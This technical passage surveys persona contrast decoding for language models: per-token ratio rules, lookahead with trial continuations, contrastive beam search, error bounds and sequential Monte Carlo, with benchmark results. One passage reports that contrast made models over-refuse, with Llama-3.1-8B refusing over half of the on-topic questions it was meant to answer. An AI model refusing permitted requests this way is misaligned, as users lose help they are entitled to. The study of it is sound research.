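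Even a large ratio may have little to do with the trait. *Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared a model's token probabilities with and without added context. For the 24 word forms that shifted most, the average shift was 0.08 when the context was an instruction and 0.44 when it was a full solution. Mostly the same words shifted in both cases, while numbers and symbols stayed comparatively stable. Some words may be sensitive to any change of prompt, and a persona contrast would amplify them along with the trait.

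Looking only at a model's most probable answers can also make two personas seem more alike than they are. With the prompt alone, Qwen-2.5-14B was almost as accurate when playing a student who is bad at maths as when playing a good one, but contrast at $\lambda = 1$ cut the bad student's accuracy by about two thirds. The prompt had already shifted the probabilities towards the bad student's answers, but too little to change which token was most probable.

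### What five benchmarks show

That result comes from the fullest test of persona contrast so far. In January 2026, Dong and colleagues applied the rule to five open-weight models on five benchmarks, always at temperature 0. Besides playing good and bad maths students, the models had to

- follow checkable instructions, such as using no commas or writing at least 300 words;
- refuse questions outside an assigned role, such as medical assistant;
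- adopt opinions and personality traits from short statements about a persona;
- write like people aged 6, 12, 18 and 25.

The table shows how the main results changed between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 2$. The unwanted prompt was a generic assistant prompt.

| Model | Accuracy as bad student | Accuracy as good student | Off-topic questions refused | On-topic questions accepted | Reading-level error (grades) |
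|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88% → 30% | 91% → 83% | 66% → 86% | 53% → 25% | 2.80 → 2.10 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 91% → 11% | 92.5% → 75.5% | 33% → 59% | 89% → 75% | 3.36 → 1.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 94.5% → 21.5% | 95% → 83% | 52% → 79% | 90% → 73% | 2.74 → 2.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% → 12.5% | 83.5% → 65.5% | 18% → 81% | 99% → 44% | 1.66 → 1.39 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 19% → 10.5% | 89% → 81.5% | 50% → 77% | 80% → 61% | 3.13 → 2.55 |

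Contrast moved every model towards the requested behaviour on all three harder tasks: failing at maths, refusing questions and writing at a set level. It also made every model better at adopting opinions from a single persona statement. On the checkable instructions, strict accuracy rose in all five models at $\lambda = 1$, by 8.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 1 to 2.5 points for the others. At $\lambda = 2$, four of the five did worse than with no contrast.

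The contrast also lowered accuracy as a good student by 7.5 to 18 points at $\lambda = 2$, although at $\lambda = 1$ only Llama-3.1-8B lost more than 3 points. Acceptance of on-topic questions fell in every model in the main results, although Dong and colleagues write that it stays stable. Llama-3.1-8B refused more than half of the questions it was supposed to answer. The contrast apparently amplified refusal in general, as well as the ability to tell which questions to refuse.

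A more specific unwanted prompt, which described an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of its role, largely fixed this. With this prompt at $\lambda = 2$, Llama-3.1-8B still accepted 97% of on-topic questions and refused 55% of off-topic ones. However, when the off-topic questions were disguised, all five models refused fewer of them than with the generic prompt. Llama-3.1-8B refused 3.5%, compared with 30% with the generic prompt.

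The reading-level averages don't show that some prompts produced text that was too advanced and others text that was too simple. When asked to write as a six-year-old, Qwen-2.5-14B still wrote more than four grades above the target at $\lambda = 2$. With one of the prompts for an 18-year-old, its writing went from 2.4 grades above the target to 2.9 grades below it.

These tests tell us little about traits that need lookahead, because none of the five benchmarks isolates a trait that depends on a neutral opening. Reading level depends on word and sentence length throughout the text, so it is close to a slight lean in word choice, for which the toy model predicts that contrast should work. Refusal is usually settled in the first few words, where the two prompts already lead to different predictions. The maths score depends only on the final answer, not on whether the student misread the question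 early on and then reasoned sensibly from the mistake.

Dong and colleagues did not compare the rule with any method that samples from the whole-text target. Their results show that the rule changes behaviour a great deal, but not how close it comes to that target. Tests at temperature 0 also cannot measure how often each answer would appear under sampling.

The benefits of contrast also depend on how developers trained the model. Mu and colleagues contrasted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's predictions with and without its system prompt, which improved its performance on most of their benchmarks. After they trained the same model on pairs of good and bad responses to system prompts, contrast offered little or no further improvement.

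### Where the prompts disagree within a response

Whether the gap matters in practice depends on where real personas differ. Several recent experiments score the same text token by token under two conditions, so they measure something close to the token ratio.

Token-by-token contrast can catch refusals because a safety prompt changes the model's predictions early, at the words that would commit it to complying. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen3 model's predictions with and without a safety prompt, using the model's responses to 500 harmful requests. The divergence spiked within the first 10 tokens and declined after about the 30th. Some of the largest differences were at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly".

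*Production and Perception in LLMs* (Marklová, Milička and colleagues, 2026) reports a slower decline. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write poems on 1,089 subjects, then measured how the probability of each word changed when the prompt asked the model to rate the poem instead of writing it. According to their fitted curve, the average change roughly halved between the 10th and the 100th token. In three of the five models tested, the change faded towards the level caused by just rewording the prompt, but it stayed higher in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. These prompts describe tasks rather than personas, but the pattern resembles the falling surprisal in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*.

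Evidence of a trait is often spread unevenly across tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared prompts that induce a trait with neutral ones on more than 14,000 generated texts. On average, five tokens carried 71% of the total absolute log-ratio in texts generated with a prompt for malicious responses, and 67% in texts generated with a prompt for a love of owls. If the evidence were spread evenly over 100 tokens, five would carry 5%.

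Which tokens matter can vary with the task. In *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) weight training tokens using the log-ratio of each token's probability with and without a description of the user. They argue that personal style matters most in writing tasks, and that facts about the user matter most in conversation. Their weighting helped much more with reviews and opinion pieces than with scientific abstracts, which leave less room for a personal style.

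A few decisive tokens may carry only part of a trait. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. When both versions answered ordinary science questions, their most probable next tokens differed at only about 2% of positions. Smaller models trained on these answers picked up the difference in attitude. Leaving the 2% out of training reduced the gap in harm avoidance from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points for one small model and from 27.7 to 19.6 for another, so the remaining 98% of tokens still carried part of the trait. The experiment compares trained models instead of prompts, but it suggests that a disposition can be partly concentrated in a few tokens and partly spread across the rest.

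The word "how" marked a difference in 35% of its appearances in answers from the harm-accepting version, and never in answers from the other version. A ratio calculated from the preceding text can capture this dependence on context, which a list of persona words would miss.

The gap depends on whether some openings lead to more disagreement than others, so none of these measurements gives its size directly. An average for each position shows only where two prompts tend to disagree. In the error example, disagreement after the first step varies between replies, but the average would be the same if every reply disagreed by the average amount, and then there would be no gap. To measure the gap, we would need to follow several different openings and compare the total disagreement after each.

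Holding the text fixed also removes one of the main ways a persona can act, which is by leading the model to write something different. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) replaced the first token of a model's reasoning but kept the later text the same, and found that this mainly affected predictions at a small fraction of later positions. In ordinary generation, a different first token could also lead to entirely different text. *As X, Do Y* (2026) argues that a persona should change what a model talks about as well as its next few token probabilities. It therefore also generated new text and looked for characteristic phrases, such as "single point of failure" for an engineer. For traits that show only when the subject gives them an occasion, a change of subject may matter more than any change in wording.

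### Persona drift in long conversations

A persona may weaken over a long conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested models repeatedly during extended dialogues and found that they followed their assigned personas less closely over time. Their personality scores moved away from the persona's and towards those of the same model with no persona, especially when the conversation was about completing a task.

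Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes their proposed explanation, that the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation gets longer. One of their remedies increases the model's attention to that prompt, but Mu and colleagues tried several versions of it and saw little improvement.

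Mu and colleagues also tested distraction directly by filling the conversation with 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task. Adding more examples made the model less likely to follow its system prompt when they were spread over several turns, but not when they were all in one message. The form of the conversation therefore matters as well as the number of tokens.

Drift is a separate problem from the missing future correction. If a model given the wanted prompt starts to behave as it would without it, the ratios between its token probabilities with and without the prompt should approach 1. A contrast of fixed strength then has less and less effect, just when a stronger one is needed. Better lookahead within one reply would not restore the lost difference between the two sets of predictions. This account of the ratios is an inference, because these studies measure behaviour.

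### What activations add

Other experiments measure activations, the internal numbers a model computes before it produces token probabilities. A trait can strongly affect the activations without changing the probability of the next word, so these findings cannot be converted directly into token ratios.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) identified a direction in a model's activations that separates its default assistant character from other roles. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, three models stayed near the assistant end when discussing coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the change from one turn to the next. Whether a trait has a chance to appear may therefore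 depend heavily on what the user says next, which the whole-text target for a single reply does not include.

The trace may also appear and disappear within a conversation. In a preliminary experiment, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) found that the activity associated with a persona was present while the model generated its own words, but not while it processed the user's. One possible explanation is that the model recovers the persona by attending to its own earlier turns.

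In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) followed eight reasoning roles through individual responses. Activations for the "interpreter", which restates the problem, were strongest at the beginning, and those for the "arbiter", which commits to an answer, were strongest at the end. But the most active role often did not match the role that another model assigned to the text. In two of the four models tested, guessing the most common roles predicted the assigned role better than activations did. Activations are therefore an unreliable guide to where a persona becomes visible in the writing.

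Some traits may show only across a whole clause. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, searched one model's activations for features linked to five broad personality traits. The feature for agreeableness responded to words expressing empathy and compassion, whereas the one for conscientiousness often peaked at the end of a passage, where it may reflect the meaning of the preceding text. The late peak could mean that individual words barely reveal the trait, or it could be a delayed response to words whose token ratios were already large.

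## Looking ahead with trial continuations and multi-token chunks

The per-token rule goes wrong when one opening leads to more disagreement between the personas than another, because it picks the opening before the disagreement appears. A program can estimate where an opening leads by finishing the text a few times and scoring the results. It can also delay the choice by writing several tokens at a time and comparing the longer pieces.

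### Estimating the correction from trial continuations

The future correction is a sum over every possible continuation, but we can rewrite it as an average over the continuations that the base would write. An average can be estimated from a few samples:

$$\zeta_t(v) = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\prod_{s>t} r_s^{\lambda}\right] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} R_m^{\lambda} .$$

Here $R_m$ is the ratio for the $m$-th trial continuation, counting only the tokens after the candidate $v$. At each step the program lists a few likely tokens as candidates, generates $M$ continuations from each one and averages $R^\lambda$ over them. It multiplies each candidate's usual weight by this average, rescales the weights and picks a token. It then discards the continuations and repeats the process for the next token.

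In the A/B example, the true correction is 8.11 after A and 1 after B, and the target opens with A 84.4% of the time. Suppose the program completes each opening once, greedily. After A it writes X, which has a ratio of 9, so it gives A a probability of 3.6/4.2, or 0.857, which is close to the exact 0.844.

Greedy completion works here only because the most probable continuation is typical. Suppose instead that after A the dog lover chooses X 40% of the time and the cat lover 4%. The true correction is then 4.4, and the target opens with A 74% of the time. But the greedy continuation is now Y, with a ratio of 0.625, so the program would open with A only 29% of the time, which is further from the target than the 40% it would get with no lookahead.

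Random continuations avoid this problem but create another, because a token's probability then depends on which continuation is drawn. In the original example, a random continuation from A is X 90% of the time, which gives A a probability of 0.857. The other 10% of the time it is Y, with a ratio of 1/9, and A's probability falls to 0.069. Overall, the program opens with A 77.8% of the time.

This is too low even though the estimate of the correction is right on average (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1/9 ≈ 8.11). The bias comes from rescaling, which puts the estimate for A in both the numerator and the denominator of A's probability, so the probability levels off as the estimate grows. An estimate of 9 instead of 8.11 raises A's probability by only 0.013, while an estimate of 1/9 lowers it by 0.775.

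Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove that this bias shrinks in proportion to $1/M$. They study power sharpening, the special case of contrast in which the unwanted distribution is uniform. To reduce the bias further they use the jackknife, an old statistical method that recalculates the probability with each trial continuation left out in turn. The recalculated values show how the result changes with the number of trials, and the method extrapolates from that change. The remaining bias shrinks in proportion to $1/M^2$. For the A/B example, the average probabilities of opening with A are:

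| Trial continuations per opening | Plain average | With the jackknife |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.778 | not defined |
| 2 | 0.830 | 0.882 |
| 4 | 0.840 | 0.846 |
| 8 | 0.842 | 0.844 |

With only two trials, the jackknife overshoots and makes the error larger. It can also produce impossible values. For example, if one trial is X and the other is Y, the corrected probability of A is 1.04, which the program cuts back to 1.

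### When trial continuations add more noise than information

The A/B example needs few trials because its continuations are one token long. In a long text, the ratios of individual continuations can differ enormously. This can happen even when the per-token rule is already exact, as in the last section's text with 500 choices between a plain and a formal word.

Trial continuations would add too much noise. The logarithm of the ratio for a random 500-token continuation has a standard deviation of about 4.5 nats, so one estimate can easily be 90 times as large as another. With one trial per candidate, the program would open with the plain word about 54% of the time instead of the correct 64.6%. Ordinary prompting would produce the plain word 55% of the time, so the noise cancels the effect of the contrast at that step. Reducing the standard error of the estimated correction to the size of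 the correction itself would take about 90 million trials.

Rare continuations cause a similar problem. If 1% of continuations have a ratio of 1,000 and the rest have a ratio near 1, the true correction is about 11. With eight trials, there is a 92% chance that none of them is a rare continuation, in which case the estimated correction is about 1. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives this as a reason to avoid sampled lookahead for rare traits. Stopping each trial after a fixed number of tokens reduces the noise, but it also leaves out any disagreement that comes later.

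Trial continuations also take a lot of computation. For a 500-token reply with eight candidates per step and eight trials per candidate, the program would generate 32,000 completions. At an average of 250 tokens each, that is 8 million tokens for one reply.

### Trial continuations in translation and reasoning

An early use of trial continuations was in machine translation. English sentences with different meanings can end up with the same translation. For example, "I cut my finger" and "I cut my finger off" got the same French translation. In *Lost in Machine Translation*, Cohn-Gordon and Goodman (2019) wanted a translator that chose words that would let a listener recover the original sentence. Their listener was a second model that translated in the opposite direction and could only process complete sentences.

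At each step, their program therefore took two candidate words, completed the German sentence greedily from each, and computed how probable the original English sentence was given each result. They translated 750 news sentences into German this way, then used Google Translate to turn them back into English. The match with the original English, measured by BLEU score (the overlap in words and phrases between two texts), rose from 43.35 to 47.34. The German also matched human translations slightly better, at 38.29 against 37.42. The experiment tested translation, not personas, and its baseline had no listener, so the gain combines the effect of the listener with the effect of looking ahead.

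Ji and colleagues used random continuations on maths, coding and science questions. To reduce computation, they worked in blocks of 192 tokens, with eight candidates per block and eight trial continuations per candidate. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, was 62.8% with a lower temperature and 70.8% with lookahead. Replacing the jackknife bias correction with a plain average lowered scores by 4.29% on average across three models and three benchmarks.

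They also compared samples with the target directly, which few of these experiments do. In a toy problem with four possible texts, a model plans its answer with probability 0.4 and otherwise guesses. Raising whole-text probabilities to the fourth power increases planning to 55%, while raising token probabilities to the fourth power reduces it to 16.5%. At small budgets, trial continuations came closer to the correct distribution than an earlier method that repeatedly rewrites parts of a draft. However, a test with four short texts is easy and gives little evidence about noise in long ones.

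### Lookahead for personas and dialogue

Two recent persona methods still work token by token, without looking ahead. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) contrasts prompts for high and low levels of the Big Five personality traits and finds that a model's questionnaire scores follow the strength of the contrast fairly smoothly. *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation* (2026) compares predictions with and without each attribute of a role-play character and gives more weight to the attributes that matter most at that point in the text.

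Weng and colleagues look ahead without trial continuations. They first train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. In this simpler model, the future text depends only on the current hidden state, which is one of a limited number, so a program can sum over all continuations exactly. They then give every word in the vocabulary a fixed weight for each persona, and score a text by multiplying the weights of its words. The expected score of the finished text serves as the future correction, and computing it adds only about 10% to generation time.

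Weng and colleagues fitted weights for 76 characters in roughly three seconds each, using about 300 question-and-answer pairs per character. For nearly all the characters, a classifier rated the steered output as more in character than output from GPT-2 Large with a role instruction. This is a weak baseline because GPT-2's developers did not train it to follow instructions. The fixed weights also limit what the method can express. When asked to define freedom in the role of Thor, the steered Gemma-2B model used fitting vocabulary but talked about Loki and Odin in the third person instead of speaking as Thor.

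To write in a particular user's style, *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) generates several complete responses and uses a reward model to choose one. With a perfect reward model, the expected quality of the chosen response grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of candidates by the same factor. Scoring complete responses removes the need to predict how a partial response will continue, but the program can only choose among texts the model has already written.

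Dialogue researchers have instead simulated the conversation that follows a reply. Wu, Galley and colleagues (*CollabLLM*, 2025) wanted assistants to ask useful questions when a request is unclear, so they had a second model play the user for up to three further turns and scored each reply by the conversation it led to. On document editing, a model judge's rating for interactivity rose from 46 to 92 out of 100, compared with 62 for a prompt that encouraged follow-up questions. Simulating more turns generally improved the results, and all three lengths tested beat scoring the reply alone. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) also simulates several turns after each candidate reply, then has an evaluator compare the resulting conversations.

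Both methods use the scores to train a model, not to correct its distribution during generation. Their results show that later turns contain useful evidence about a reply, but not whether trial continuations bring persona contrast closer to its whole-text target.

### Contrastive beam search

Tan and colleagues use their pair of reasoning prompts to score longer pieces of text, in a method they call contrastive beam search. The program works as follows:

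1. It starts 16 drafts and extends each by up to 32 tokens, sampled from the base at temperature 1.
2. It scores every draft under three contexts: the question alone, the question with the excellent-reasoning introduction, and the question with the wrong-reasoning introduction.
3. It sets finished drafts aside, removes duplicates and keeps the four unfinished drafts with the highest scores.
4. It copies each of these to bring the number back to 16, and extends them again.

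The score is an average over the tokens written so far:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\big[\log p_0(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + \lambda \log r_t\big].$$

When all drafts have finished or reached 3,072 tokens, the program returns the one with the highest score. Averaging prevents long drafts from scoring lower merely because they contain more tokens, but it also means the program no longer ranks texts by their probability under the target, which depends on the sum.

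The idea of pruning drafts by log-ratio after each chunk is at least two years older. In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) steered a large model with the log-ratio between a small model tuned on human preferences and its untuned version. They argued that the ratio for a partial text is a good guide to the finished text. The exact version of this argument is that the ratio so far equals the average final ratio over the continuations that $p_-$ would write. In the A/B example, the ratio after A is 1, and the cat lover's continuations average 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9, which is also 1. With base $p_+$, though, the correction averages over the dog lover's continuations, which gives 8.11. The partial ratio is therefore sufficient in the case where the per-token rule was already exact, with base $p_-$ and strength 1.

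Tan and colleagues tested four models on maths (MATH500), Python programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The table compares ordinary beam search, which ranks drafts by base probability alone, with contrastive search at $\lambda = 0.25$.

| Model | Maths | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 39.8% → 48.0% | 20.7% → 23.8% | 9.1% → 10.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 65.6% → 67.2% | 56.0% → 60.4% | 17.7% → 24.7% |
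| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% → 61.0% | 70.7% → 74.4% | 24.7% → 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 43.2% → 46.2% | 49.4% → 51.2% | 29.3% → 36.9% |

At this strength, contrastive search beat ordinary beam search and low-temperature sampling in all 12 comparisons. It also won or tied against Ji and colleagues' power sampling in 11 of 12 when we take the better of two strengths each time. At $\lambda = 0.25$ alone, it beat the better of two power-sampling variants in eight. A strength of 0.7 sometimes hurt performance. On the science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.5% at that strength, lower than with ordinary beam search.

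The improvement depended on what the two prompts said. On MATH500, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.398 with no contrast and 0.509 when the prompts contrasted excellent with wrong reasoning. With neutral prompts, which assigned the response to "control group one" or "control group two", it scored 0.380, so extra prompt text alone doesn't explain the improvement. The 0.509 is higher than both contrastive scores for the same model in the main comparison (0.480 and 0.436), so the settings probably differed.

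Contrastive search took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary beam search, which took about twice as long as plain sampling. When ordinary beam search was given 24 drafts instead of 16 on MATH500, contrastive search still did better for every model with at least one of the two contrast strengths.

Accuracy peaked at a chunk length of 32 tokens. Shorter chunks gave the program too little text to score, while longer ones left it fewer chances to drop a bad draft. The best length for a persona could be quite different, because a chunk helps only if the relevant evidence arrives before the program starts discarding drafts. In the earlier error example, both personas recheck their answer 10% of the time. Suppose the admission of a mistake comes about 100 tokens later, after three rounds of pruning, and nothing before it affects the scores of the rechecking drafts. Only 34% of runs would still have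 a rechecking draft after the first round, and 22% after the third. So at most 22% of replies could admit the error, compared with 41% under the whole-text target at $\lambda = 1$ and 10% under the per-token rule.

### What the error bound guarantees

Tan and colleagues also bound how far the results of chunk-level scoring can be from the target. They measure this with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set of texts. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no texts in common.

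Let $r_{\max}$ be the largest absolute log-ratio that any token can have. With chunks of $K$ tokens in a text of $T$ tokens, the bound for the whole text is

$$\lambda\, r_{\max}\,\frac{T(T-K)}{2K} .$$

For $T = 1000$, $K = 32$ and $\lambda r_{\max} = 0.1$, the bound is about 1,500, which is uninformative because no distance can exceed 1. It falls below 1 only for texts shorter than about 46 tokens, which is less than two chunks. The value 0.1 is also generous, since it requires every token's ratio, raised to the power $\lambda$, to be at most 1.11. In the example about iron, "Very" had a ratio of 6, which becomes 1.57 when raised to the power $\lambda = 0.25$.

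The last step of the proof makes the bound much larger than necessary. Before that step, the bound is a sum of about 31 terms, one for each scoring point. Each term is at most 1, but almost all are very close to 1, so the total is still about 30. A tighter version of the theorem, which assumes that the average log-ratio under the base is zero at every token, gives about 38 for the same values.

The formula does show why chunks might help. Scoring token by token gives a bound of about 50,000, roughly 33 times as large, because the program makes more decisions and has less text to base each one on. But both bounds are far above 1, so we can't compare them to determine which method has the smaller error. The theorem also describes a program that samples from the approximate distribution at each scoring point, whereas contrastive beam search keeps the highest-scoring drafts.

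### Searching for a text is different from sampling one

Contrastive beam search keeps the best drafts, so it searches for one high-scoring text, whereas a sampler has to return each text with its target probability. In the A/B example, suppose a program writes 16 complete texts from $p_+$ and returns the one with the highest score at $\lambda = 1$. At least one of the 16 is almost certain to be "A X", so the program returns it 99.9% of the time, although its target probability is only 84.3%.

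The score suits search better than sampling. The drafts already come from the base, so texts with high probability under the base appear more often, and including $\log p_0$ in the score favours them a second time. To correct the proportions, the program would have to choose at random among complete drafts, weighting each by $R^\lambda$ alone.

Searching can also make a flawed score more harmful. In the iron example, the reply in which a child announces "I'm six!" and then gives the adult answer has a 62% probability under the whole-text target. Choosing the draft with the highest total log-score from 16 complete drafts would produce that reply about 81% of the time. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that beam search is more vulnerable to scoring errors than random selection with weighted drafts, because it treats its scores as exact. In the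 paper's experiments on maths problems, random selection needed between a quarter and a sixteenth of the computation that search did.

Higher accuracy therefore does not show that a method samples more closely from the target distribution. If a maths problem has one right answer, a method that always finds it scores perfectly, however badly it distorts the distribution over texts. One of Tan and colleagues' tests supports this. They generated 16 complete answers with Qwen2.5-7B and ranked them by base probability and contrast, using ten pairs of prompts. These scores needed no correction because complete answers have no remaining text to predict, yet the gains were marginal. Pruning partial drafts had helped more, although its scores ignored everything after the current chunk. The advantage of chunks in these tests seems to come from reaching good answers that 16 independent attempts would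 miss, rather than from approximating the target more accurately.

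## Reweighting many drafts and learning to predict the future correction

Like contrastive beam search, sequential Monte Carlo grows many drafts in parallel, but it chooses among them at random, using weights that offset the per-token rule's error. These weights need almost no extra computation because the rule already calculates them as its step normalisers.

### Step normalisers as importance weights

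Importance sampling is an old statistical technique for sampling from a difficult distribution. A program draws from an easier distribution, called the proposal, and weights each draw by how much more probable it is under the target. If the per-token rule is the proposal, a complete draft has the weight

$$w(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,R(y)^{\lambda}}{q(y)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} Z_t .$$

This is the product that separated the rule from the whole-text target. The program works as follows:

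1. It starts $M$ drafts, each with weight 1.
2. At each step it multiplies every draft's weight by that draft's $Z_t$, then picks the next token by the per-token rule.
3. When all drafts are complete, it returns one of them, chosen with probability proportional to its weight.

In the A/B example, a draft that opens with A ends up with weight 8.11, and a draft that opens with B keeps weight 1.

| Drafts | Chance that the returned text opens with A |
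|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.587 |
| 4 | 0.733 |
| 8 | 0.802 |
| limit | 0.844 |

With one draft there is nothing to choose between, so the result is the same as under the per-token rule. With two drafts, both start with B in 36% of runs, and no weighting can produce an A in those runs.

The Metropolis–Hastings rule uses the same weights to determine whether a new draft replaces the current one. It always accepts a heavier draft, and accepts a lighter one with probability equal to its weight divided by the current draft's. A text that opens with A always replaces one that opens with B, and the reverse happens 12% of the time. After two, four and eight drafts in total, the chance of A is 0.610, 0.779 and 0.839, slightly better than with reweighting.

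Theodoropoulos and colleagues use this rule for power sharpening. Their program keeps several texts, each at a different degree of sharpening, and repeatedly rewrites their endings. It also lets texts at neighbouring degrees swap places, so a text found under weak sharpening can move up to the strongest level. They also found a bias in earlier samplers, which regenerated a text only up to its current length and so could shorten it but never lengthen it. In their toy model with an ordinary token and an end marker, such a sampler settles at a total variation distance of 1/2 from the target, while theirs converges to the target.

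### How many drafts are enough

If one draft has nearly all the weight, the others contribute almost nothing. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted drafts the set is worth:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_m w_m\right)^2}{\sum_m w_m^2} .$$

The effective sample size is 2.5 for two drafts that open with A and two that open with B, and 1.8 for one A and three Bs. For four Bs it is 4, the highest possible value, even though texts that open with A have 84% of the target's probability and none of the drafts do. All four drafts open with B in 13% of four-draft runs. A low effective sample size is therefore a reliable warning, but a high one can mean that every draft missed the same texts.

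The number of drafts we need grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the target to the proposal, according to a 2018 result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that Chan and colleagues cite. This is because a typical text from the target is about $e^{D_{\text{KL}}}$ times as probable under the target as under the proposal, so the proposal has to produce roughly that many drafts before one like it appears. In the A/B example, the divergence is 0.42 nats and the factor is only 1.5. But divergences add up over independent passages, so the factor is 67 for a reply made of ten such passages and 1.3 billion for one made of fifty.

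Resampling avoids much of this growth. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) explains that plain importance sampling corrects its weights only after a text is complete, whereas resampling shifts computation to promising partial texts during generation. At a resampling step, the program draws $M$ drafts from the current set with replacement, in proportion to their weights, so high-weight drafts get copied and low-weight ones usually disappear. It then makes all the weights equal and continues generating.

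With ten A/B passages, 80% of texts under the target have at least eight about pets. If the program writes eight drafts and weights them only once they are complete, fewer than 10% of runs contain even one such draft. If it instead resamples the eight drafts after every passage, it returns such a text 68% of the time, because each resampling step only has to correct one passage.

### When the evidence arrives too late

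Resampling worked well there because each normaliser appeared immediately after the choice it corrected. If X or Y instead came 200 tokens after A or B, and the personas differed only in details of wording over those tokens, the normalisers would vary for reasons unrelated to the opening and would still trigger resampling.

Each resampling step can remove a good opening by chance. With eight drafts, a draft of exactly average weight has a 34% chance of getting no copies in one step, and a 59% chance of having no descendants left after three such steps. If resampling continues for long enough, all eight drafts descend from the same opening, which is A in 40% of runs. When the personas later disagree, either every draft gets the factor of 8.11 or none does, so the relative weights don't change. The program then chooses the opening no better than the per-token rule does.

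*Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) examines this loss of ancestral diversity in diffusion language models, which fill in positions across a text instead of writing from left to right. It points out that the effective sample size does not reveal the loss. Eight drafts that share one opening can have equal weights, which gives an effective sample size of 8. Never resampling would keep the different openings, but the number of drafts needed would again grow exponentially.

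The judged target is the extreme case, because the judge can score only a complete text. As *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) notes, standard sequential Monte Carlo then gets no guidance at the intermediate steps. Growing drafts in parallel therefore has no advantage over writing complete texts and having the judge score each one.

Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare weights based only on past tokens with weights that include the future correction in *Sampling for Quality*. They prove that weights including the correction predict a draft's final weight with the smallest mean squared error, and that weights from past tokens can be far off when the correction is not close to 1. Estimating the correction with trial continuations for every draft would take a lot of compute, so their program does this only for some drafts. It resamples using the weights from past tokens, then looks for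 low-scoring drafts that resampling has duplicated. For each one, it proposes a new version of the last few blocks, estimates the correction for the old and new versions, and applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule to choose between them.

With Qwen2.5-7B, this method scored 87.8% on HumanEval and 78.4% on MATH500, better than reinforcement learning with the standard GRPO algorithm. Rewards for good answers guided the method, not persona ratios, but its design suggests that a program needs to look ahead only where resampling has left it with several copies of a weak draft.

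### Training a model to predict the correction

A program has to generate new trial continuations for every partial text. Zhao and colleagues instead train a network to predict where a partial text will lead. They call it a twist function, written $\psi_t$. Its ideal value is the average final score over the continuations that the base would write:

$$\psi_t^*(y_{\leq t}) = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[\phi(y) \mid y_{\leq t}\big] .$$

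For the whole-text target, the score $\phi$ is $R^\lambda$. The ratios of the tokens already written are fixed, so we can move them outside the average:

$$\psi_t^*(y_{\leq t}) = \Big(\prod_{s \leq t} r_s^{\lambda}\Big)\, \zeta_t .$$

The ideal twist is therefore the evidence so far multiplied by the future correction. The recursion given earlier for the future correction becomes a plain average over the next token:

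$$\psi_t^*(y_{\leq t}) = \sum_v p_0(v \mid y_{\leq t})\, \psi_{t+1}^*(y_{\leq t}, v) .$$

In the A/B example the first token's ratio is 1, so the twist after A is simply the future correction, 8.11.

The program can then choose each next token with probability proportional to its base probability times the twist:

$$q_\psi(v \mid y_{<t}) \propto p_0(v \mid y_{<t})\, \psi_t(y_{<t}, v) .$$

With the ideal twist, this is the exact token-by-token rule, all drafts have equal weights, and one is enough. Where a simpler rule was already exact, the ideal twist is known and needs no training.

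A trained twist will be wrong to some extent, and importance weights can correct for this. At each step, the program multiplies a draft's weight by

$$\frac{\sum_v p_0(v \mid y_{<t})\, \psi_t(y_{<t}, v)}{\psi_{t-1}(y_{<t})},$$

and at the last step it replaces the predicted score with the true one. The predictions then cancel from one step to the next, leaving the ratio of target to proposal. A poor twist raises the number of drafts needed but doesn't change the distribution that the sampler approaches, provided that it never rules out a text the target allows. Suppose the network estimates 4 for A instead of 8.11. A single draft then opens with A 72.7% of the time, and reweighting raises this to 79.5% with two drafts and 83.4% with eight.

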